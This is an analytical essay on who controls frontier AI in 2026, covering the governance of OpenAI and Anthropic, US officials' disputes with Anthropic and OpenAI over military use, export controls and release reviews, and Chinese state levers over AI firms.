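OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but said it "may be a while" before it went ahead (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A month earlier, it had won a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, tried to remove Altman and undo the conversion. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether the conversion was proper.

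In 2023 Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special class of shares. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), these shares entitled the trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the head of the drug company Novartis had joined the board. The trust now elects four of the seven directors. Its chair runs a health charity, and the other trustees include the former central banker Ben Bernanke. The trustees choose their own successors.

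A single share, held by a company whose members are seven of the founders, governs the other three seats. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted to shield its leaders from outside shareholders. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven decide how to cast the vote. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining.

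Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers share the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot outvote founders who vote together.

SpaceX has a much simpler arrangement, in which ordinary shares have one vote and Musk's special shares have ten. investingLive (2026) reported that he held 85.1% of the votes before the listing in June 2026. JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports that an amended prospectus put his share after the listing at more than 82%. He can elect every director. The charter also allows him to run businesses that compete with SpaceX (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares give him the same kind of majority at Meta. Neither company has an outside body like the trust or the Foundation.

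| Company | Who elects the directors | Position of other shareholders | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, all of them | Microsoft had about 27% of the stock in October 2025 but appoints no directors | Confidential filing in June 2026, no date set |
| Anthropic | The trust, four; the founders' share normally decides the other three | Public shareholders have 49.9% of the general vote; Amazon and Google have none | Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
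| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, with over 82% of the votes | One vote per ordinary share, too few to matter | Nasdaq, since June 2026 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares | One vote per ordinary share, too few to matter | Nasdaq, since 2012 |

### Have managers displaced owners?

At SpaceX and Meta, control has not passed from owners to managers. Berle and Means's managers had control because shareholders were scattered, but Musk and Zuckerberg exercise control through their own shares. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) puts Musk's share of the equity at about 42%. His share of the votes is larger, but he is still a very large owner. Zeitlin's method of tracing family ties isn't needed to identify who controls either company.

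Anthropic looks more like the company Berle and Means feared. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and that another block, of 847 million, is about 5% of the company. By that measure the seven founders own roughly a tenth of the stock, and they could give nearly all of it away and still have their 50.1% of the vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, without a vote on general matters. Unlike the Pennsylvania Railroad's, this arrangement was deliberate. Cities Service used the same device a century ago, and the investors who bought Anthropic's shares could have read that they would not affect any election "regardless of how they vote".

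Investors have become used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors presumably accept these terms because they expect to make money anyway. James and Soref found that chief executives lost their jobs over poor profits, whoever controlled the company, which suggests why votes may matter less than returns. That finding is less reassuring for shareholders in a company like SpaceX, where the chief executive can block their own dismissal.

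Suppliers can have a hold on Anthropic without votes, through contracts that settle when it can draw on promised financing, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it fails to pay its rent. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing. About $71 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. The listing and a private share sale on the same day raised about $117 billion, enough to cover that year with $46 billion left over. The money raised includes $12.5 billion from Google and AMD, which had earlier promised it only on certain conditions. So Anthropic's managers are freer than they were in the summer, for perhaps a year or two. Zinner adds that the existence of these contractual rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

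If the founders and the trust disagree, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three. But the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it would have to act through the directors, whose main power is to fire the chief executive, as OpenAI's board tried to do in 2023. In June, Gioino reported that a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. Fried approved of this because guardians who can lose their posts have a reason not to go too far. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, concludes from a close reading of the October prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, Anthropic's charter gives managers and staff a formal way to prevail over the trust, whereas OpenAI's managers and staff had to threaten to leave to prevail over their board.

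Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. His judgement is about the trustees' backgrounds, and it may be unfair to people who have not yet had to make a hard decision in public. Still, nobody has seen the trust block a release that the founders wanted, and until that happens it is safest to describe Anthropic as run by its founders.

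### Rivals, customers and staff

Even a chief executive who cannot be outvoted has to worry about other labs. In June Anthropic expected many of them to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. By November Anthropic's comparison of cybersecurity scores included a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, at 61% and Mythos 5.2 at 76%, but the scores are not comparable because the labs ran the test on different tasks.

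Competition mostly pushes labs to release models early, because a lab that withholds a model loses income and may permanently lose customers to labs that release sooner. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally and will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Glasswing is evidence that a lab can resist this pressure for some months, though Anthropic gave up less than it might seem because it had other models to sell in the meantime.

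Large customers can get the terms changed. Anthropic keeps what customers send to its Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. Many businesses dislike leaving confidential material with a supplier, and Mowshowitz lists data retention on the Fable models among the reasons Anthropic had a weak third quarter by its own standards. Anthropic has since announced a system that will run the safety checks on data stored by the customer. Until it is ready, some security customers who already had an exemption can keep it. A small customer with the same objection would probably have had to find another supplier.

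Staff have the most dramatic power but the fewest chances to use it. All seven of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo's profile of the company's leadership. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati also left OpenAI and founded labs, neither of which has a guardian like the trust. Such departures create new deployers but do little to change the original lab's decisions. To change those decisions, employees need to act almost unanimously and have somewhere else to work. OpenAI's employees managed this in 2023 over who should lead the company, a much simpler question than whether a model is safe to release. They used their power to remove a check on management. In July 2026, AI employees who wanted slower development addressed their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to the US government.

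### Open weights and the case for dispersed power

Some people think these limits meaningfully disperse power. A lab's refusal applies only to its own model. Rivals catch up within a year, former employees found new labs, and prices fall quickly. Anyone with enough hardware can also run open-weight models under any rules they like. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a lab can make someone wait four months at most, it is hard to argue that its chief executive has the power of a ruler.

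For most uses I would be wrong to dismiss this, and so would anyone.

A company can summarise contracts or answer customers' emails with a model that is a few months old, and a government that Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to serve can use one too. Segal warns that AI firms could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. An open-weight model makes that threat much less serious, provided the state has chips to run it on.

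The delay matters far more when the benefit comes from being first. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai had the best open-weight model. Six to seven months earlier was March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Glasswing's partners therefore had about half a year to find and fix their flaws before comparable tools were available to everyone. An organisation that Anthropic had left out was exposed during those months, even if it got a similar model in the autumn.

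Open weights also do not change who holds other kinds of power. Somebody has to own the machines that run a large model, so a customer who escapes a lab's rules may become more dependent on a cloud company. The supply of open models depends on the labs that publish them, and any of those labs can keep its next model closed. AI revenue has not spread much either. China's six leading AI firms, which include some of the main publishers of open weights, earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

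When OpenAI filed for its listing, Altman argued that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). But wide distribution would not by itself spread control, because OpenAI could sell its models to everyone and still decide alone what those models refuse to do.

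The dispersal argument is strongest when applied to what labs cannot prevent. Anthropic could delay the spread of Mythos-level hacking tools by some months, but no single lab could have stopped it. One lab can, however, release a capability without anyone else's agreement, and if it publishes the weights, nobody can reverse the decision. Competition and open models therefore weaken a lab's power to withhold a capability much more than its power to release one.

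## How far can US officials overrule the companies?

A lab can release a model without asking anyone, but US officials can then cut off access to it. In 2026 they blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in a single evening, delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by almost two weeks and excluded Anthropic from military supply. But they have not managed to make a lab provide a model on terms it had rejected.

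### Six levers

American officials have at least six ways to pressure companies that build or host frontier AI. The table gives one recent use of each.

| Lever | A recent use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | July 2025: the Department of Defense signs an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million | A supplier can refuse the terms |
| Export control | June 2026: the Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | It does not cover sales to Americans |
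| Pre-release testing | June and July 2026: a Commerce Department centre tests GPT-5.6 before its general release | Companies take part voluntarily |
| Equity stakes | August 2025: the government takes about 10% of the chip maker Intel | It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters |
| Antitrust | September 2025: a judge bars Google from exclusive contracts for its search engine and its Gemini app | Officials had filed the case in 2020 |
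| Power and land permits | July 2025: President Trump orders agencies to speed up permits for data centres | Local authorities and grid operators make many of the decisions |

Half of these levers are of little use in a dispute that must end within weeks. An antitrust case takes years, and the Intel stake gives officials little say in the company. The order on permits was a favour to the industry. New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists it with two other orders from the same month, one to promote exports of American AI and one on the AI the government buys. Officials could threaten to withhold such favours from a particular company, but the conflicts of 2026 centred on the first three levers.

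### Is testing before release compulsory?

Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributes the cancellation to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), several prominent technology executives had also objected. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports one industry complaint, that a longer review period would slow product releases. On 2 June Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409.

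Under this order, developers choose whether to give the government access to a model before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, who can receive it weeks before the public does. The developer may also choose those partners together with officials.

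Section 3(c) of Trump's order says that nothing in the section authorises the government to require a licence or clearance to release a model. This gives companies limited protection, because it leaves every other law unchanged. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to stop a model that was already on sale.

### The Department of War and Claude

The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, began using Claude in 2024. Much of what is known about its later dispute with Anthropic comes from the uncontested facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but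 ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets on their own. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see or block the department's requests.

For a long time the department did not treat the two limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the $200 million agreement. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with people's data.

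On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industrial output, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the military needed a company that the first would label a danger to it.

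Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label. He also barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

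Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the wording of a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

The department used two laws to apply the supply chain label, and Anthropic had to contest them in different courts. Anthropic (2026) distinguishes the two in its appeal brief, though news reports often treat the label as a single decision. Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 to keep sabotaged equipment out of national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines risk more broadly. Anthropic sued over both on 9 March.

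Judge Lin, who heard the case on the older law, suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the law targets covert sabotage by an adversary and does not cover a supplier that argues openly about its terms. The department had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations required. The official responsible for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it while negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

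The government's explanation also changed during the case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off mid-operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it. A week later, Michael wrote only about the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Judge Lin saw this as one sign that the department had found its reasons after it had acted. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. But she rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against NASA and other agencies that had taken only interim steps.

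Anthropic did worse in the case over the newer law, which went to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April the court's *Order* (2026) declined to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could not recover, but gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers "during an active military conflict". They also noted that Anthropic's refusal had been good publicity, citing Claude's rise to second place in the App Store.

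On 25 September the same court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who can manipulate a product so that it stops doing its job, whatever their motives. Anthropic had said it has no kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

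The two rulings conflict less over the statutes than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but the courts disagree about why the department acted. Lin attributed the action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit's majority attributed it to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Michael's memorandum supports both explanations. It objects to terms that "would constrain" the department beyond the law, and lists Anthropic's increasingly hostile behaviour in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic refused the term and publicised its refusal on the same day.

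Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

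Until a court decides otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on its work. The contractors may still use Claude in their work for other customers. This exclusion is serious, but much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced in February, which would have covered everything those companies did.

### Should a vendor be able to say no?

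The best argument for the department is that elected officials, not a software company, are accountable for a war. Its most worrying evidence comes from Michael, who told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack.

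Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record link this to Palantir and the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the department imposed the label, Amodei told it that he had no objection to that use.

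Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer also filed a brief for the department in the D.C. Circuit. The concern is reasonable for AI in particular because a lab, unlike a missile maker, can train its next product to refuse certain requests, and the buyer may find this hard to detect in advance.

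Anthropic's case rests on the difference between refusing a customer and controlling one. If the customer can buy elsewhere, a supplier has no veto when it states its limits openly and offers to help the customer switch, as Amodei did several times. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break.

Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, so the courts only had to decide what it could do besides stop buying Claude. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

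Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, said that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If openly disagreeing about terms can get a company labeled a security risk, no supplier can safely bargain with the department.

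The government's principle justifies ending the contract, but not making the Federal Housing Finance Agency stop using Claude or requiring a company that sells boots to the army to drop it. Anthropic's principle would also be a problem if every leading lab imposed the same two limits, because the military could not get an equally good model elsewhere and a few executives would in effect be setting defence policy. That was not the situation in February, when OpenAI was ready to sign.

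### Nineteen days without Fable

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about foreign nationals that led the company to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, Fortune (2026) reported. This follows a long-standing US rule that giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country counts as an export.

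Anthropic presumably could not check every user's citizenship in one evening, so a rule about foreigners cut off Americans too. Officials may or may not have foreseen this.

The letter cited "national security authorities" but did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for finding software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so outsiders could not properly assess its legal basis.

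Anthropic obeyed the order. According to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the order a "misunderstanding" but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute. In June, then, Anthropic accepted a government veto over releases and objected only to how officials had used it. This is consistent with its refusal of Hegseth's demand in February, because blocking a dangerous product differs from requiring a company to supply a product for any lawful purpose.

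The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day. That makes nineteen days, not the two weeks given in some accounts. The announcement mentioned no conditions, but the Commerce Secretary's talk of joint work on the model's "alignment" with American interests suggests that Anthropic changed something. The change could have been a small repair to a filter or a broader promise about future releases. The announcement does not establish how much the company conceded, which matters a great deal for judging who won.

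### OpenAI agrees to wait

While Anthropic's two models were still off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI launched a preview the next day, 26 June.

Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the first GPT-5.6 customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved all of the roughly 20 companies, and Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) also reported that customers needed clearance. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. If officials could reject a customer, they had something close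 to the licensing power that the president had declined to create in Executive Order 14409 three weeks earlier.

No law obliged OpenAI to wait, and the agencies still had until 1 August to design their voluntary framework. OpenAI indicated that a staggered release was not its preferred way to launch a model. Anthropic's experience may have helped frighten it into agreeing, but OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House staff in early June, before the order against Anthropic. A company planning to sell to the government also has commercial reasons to cooperate.

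The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT 5.6. The administration had lifted its limits on the model by 8 July (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI set the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). The request had delayed access for most customers by 13 days.

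### What officials need from the companies

The Pentagon runs part of its computing on commercial clouds. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a contract worth up to $9 billion. The first three also supply Anthropic with computing capacity, and Amazon and Google own part of the company. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have forced those three to choose between Anthropic and the military, so the military could have lost some of its own cloud suppliers.

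Officials gave up the ban in court because they could find no statute for it, which is enough to explain their retreat, whether or not that danger also influenced them. But the outside groups that backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit included four technology trade associations, among them TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include some of the largest cloud providers. An order that threatened only Anthropic would probably have drawn less opposition from them.

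Relying on cloud companies gave the department some independence from Anthropic. Anthropic delivers a finished model, which the cloud companies and the department then test. Anthropic cannot see what users ask, change the installed model or switch it off. If the department had reached Claude through Anthropic's own servers, it would have had much more reason to fear a shutdown in the middle of an operation. It still depended on the cloud companies for service and on Anthropic for the next version.

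Officials also wanted to use Anthropic's models. Trump's order allowed six months for the phase-out, and he threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. In April, weeks after the label, Amodei discussed the new Mythos model with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the department that had called Anthropic a hostile party, were already starting to use it.

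The government was short of its own experts. An October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that in February 2026 the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten posts for responsible AI, according to Bot Mutiny. Hegseth demanded unrestricted use that same month. During the review of GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, so officials learned about the model partly from people whose employer wanted it released. Inspectors normally ask the maker for help when they examine something complicated, and doing so does not show that the test was lenient.

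Dependence on the companies had little visible effect on whether officials acted. The label and the June order came quickly. But the February ban allowed six months of continued use from the start, and officials relented further when some agencies started using Mythos and the Commerce Department lifted the export controls. Dependence seems to have limited how long officials kept up the pressure and how many agencies joined in.

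### Who won?

Dahl's test is to look at who prevailed in decisions where the sides wanted different things and the loser had something at stake. The disputes of 2026 included at least six such decisions.

| Decision | Who prevailed | What the other side lost |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the review in the May draft order | Companies | Officials lost time to examine models |
| Unrestricted military use of Claude | Neither | The department lost Claude; Anthropic lost the department |
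| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Anthropic | The department lost its widest sanction |
| Exclusion from the department's supply chain | The department, so far | Anthropic lost its contracts with the department |
| Foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Anthropic lost nineteen days of sales |
| Release of GPT-5.6 | White House | OpenAI lost 13 days |

No group won regularly in these six decisions, so they do not support the claim that a single elite of officials or executives rules. Officials did well when they only had to stop something. The companies did best before a rule existed, when several executives objected to a draft that affected all of them. On military use, Anthropic was alone, and its main rival took the business. This contrast fits Srnicek's view that a divided industry is easier to overrule.

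Six cases are a small sample, so I would not rely on the score. The table also includes only cases that became public, so it would miss a company that quietly dropped a usage limit to keep a government contract, or an official who decided not to make a request.

Officials were also divided among themselves. A federal judge blocked a cabinet secretary's order, and agencies kept talking to a company that the president had told them to drop. Party loyalty explains only some of this. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit's majority. Henderson, however, was appointed by another Republican, George H. W. Bush, and Lin by Joe Biden. Anthropic's best result came from a federal court, which is hard to explain if the state is treated as a single actor.

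Block's theory predicts that officials will soften rules that threaten investment. The shortened June order fits well, because executives complained about slower releases and Trump gave way before signing it. The end of the export controls fits less clearly, because officials may have worried about shutting a leading American company out of foreign markets, or they may have lifted the controls because the safeguard had been repaired. Block's explanation requires that officials were actually worried about investment, and nobody has produced a document in which an official gives that as the reason.

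The exclusion from military supply is harder for Block's theory to explain. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked about the consequences of dealing with it, and some investors were concerned. Yet the department continued the dispute for months. The government had not replaced private investors as the main source of money for AI, which weakens the case for applying Block's wartime exception, even though the D.C. Circuit mentioned an active conflict.

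A better defence of Block is that the exclusion never threatened investment in AI as a whole. It hurt Anthropic and sent business to its competitors, and investors who left Anthropic could move their money to OpenAI or Google. Much of the money stayed in Anthropic anyway, and investors bought its shares in November while the exclusion was still in force.

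## Who holds power in China, the Gulf states and Europe?

China, the Gulf states and Europe also have compute owners, deployers and state managers, but how much power each group holds varies widely from place to place. Chinese officials can steer private labs in ways American officials have not managed. The rulers of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia own data centres through state funds. European officials have strong legal powers over models, most of which are built elsewhere.

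### How Chinese officials steer private companies

Private companies build most of China's best-known models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and Huawei says its employees own it. But Segal sees "little question" that the Chinese Communist Party is in command. The party sets long-term strategy and steers the companies toward the government's goals, although the companies and the state do not always want the same things.

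A company must register a chatbot with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering it to the Chinese public, under rules in force since August 2023. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse everything that sounds political. Chinese officials can therefore veto a chatbot before release, a power the American executive order of June 2026 did not give US officials. The Chinese veto covers only services for the public in China.

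The party also has branches inside companies. Its constitution calls for one in any company that employs three or more party members. In a private company, the branch gives the party a source of information and a way to pass on its wishes, but it does not run the business.

Some companies have also sold the state a small stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that a state investor had taken a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary. One director cannot outvote two, so by Means's test the state does not control ByteDance. But the director learns what the company plans and speaks for officials who can shut down its services. By contrast, the US government's much larger stake in Intel gives officials little say.

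Chinese officials influence what hardware the labs use, mostly through unpublished guidance. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The newspaper had reported a month earlier that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

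The Chinese government can reverse a foreign purchase even after it is completed. Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, a maker of AI agents that had started in China and moved to Singapore. The government made Meta undo the deal and then limited American investment in companies with sensitive technology, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *They Fear a Leak of Technology* (2026).

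### Passports and families

These controls also cover travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The travel controls had begun at DeepSeek. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, which means employers were enforcing the state's rule on their own staff.

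By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for a short trip. These accounts come from anonymous sources. Huang Hsin-hui (2026), in *Afraid They Will All Go to the US?*, stresses that the limits are not a general ban and that outsiders do not know whether they apply to every restricted executive's family.

Published rules now support the informal ones. Since 15 September, officials have been able to stop citizens from leaving China if they break technology export rules, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the paper's news agency that the authorities can define the offences loosely, so outsiders will learn what the rules mean only from actual cases. A founder who sells a model abroad without the right paperwork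 could now lose the sale and be barred from leaving China.

No American official has claimed such a power over Anthropic's staff. This power gives the Chinese state leverage over deployers, whereas most of the levers in the United States act on contracts and products. But it also gives ambitious researchers a reason to leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers and that the United States attracts the most talented.

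### What Chinese companies still decide

Chinese AI companies make most ordinary business decisions themselves. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but withheld those of its largest, Qwen3-Max, that September. Huawei designs AI chips, builds data-centre systems around them and trains its own models, so it combines roles much as Google does. DeepSeek chooses its research, sets its prices and finds its own investors. In October 2026 it reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

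Companies also do things that officials would probably not have approved. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reports that China's internet regulator was investigating two of the country's leading labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude, an American competitor's model. Officials who approve a model before release evidently still find it hard to see how a company runs the service afterwards.

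If Block's theory applies to China, its officials should also worry about investment, and there is some evidence that they do. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them. A long crackdown on technology companies followed, and their share prices fell heavily. In February 2025 Xi Jinping encouraged private business at a meeting whose guests included Ma, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei. But the travel limits came within about a year of that meeting. Officials seem to consider business confidence when the subject is growth, but much less when they think national security is at stake.

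### A twentieth of the world's compute

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and their share had been falling. They owned roughly 1 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, while OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million. Segal puts China's share at 15% in May 2025, but that figure is based on the performance of chip clusters, while Epoch AI counts all the leading AI chips each country's companies bought.

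The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips into China in 2024. Even if all of them were H100s, they would add only about a tenth to the Chinese total. The figure also leaves out computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, for which there is no good public estimate. So 5% is a better measure of what Chinese companies own than of what they can use.

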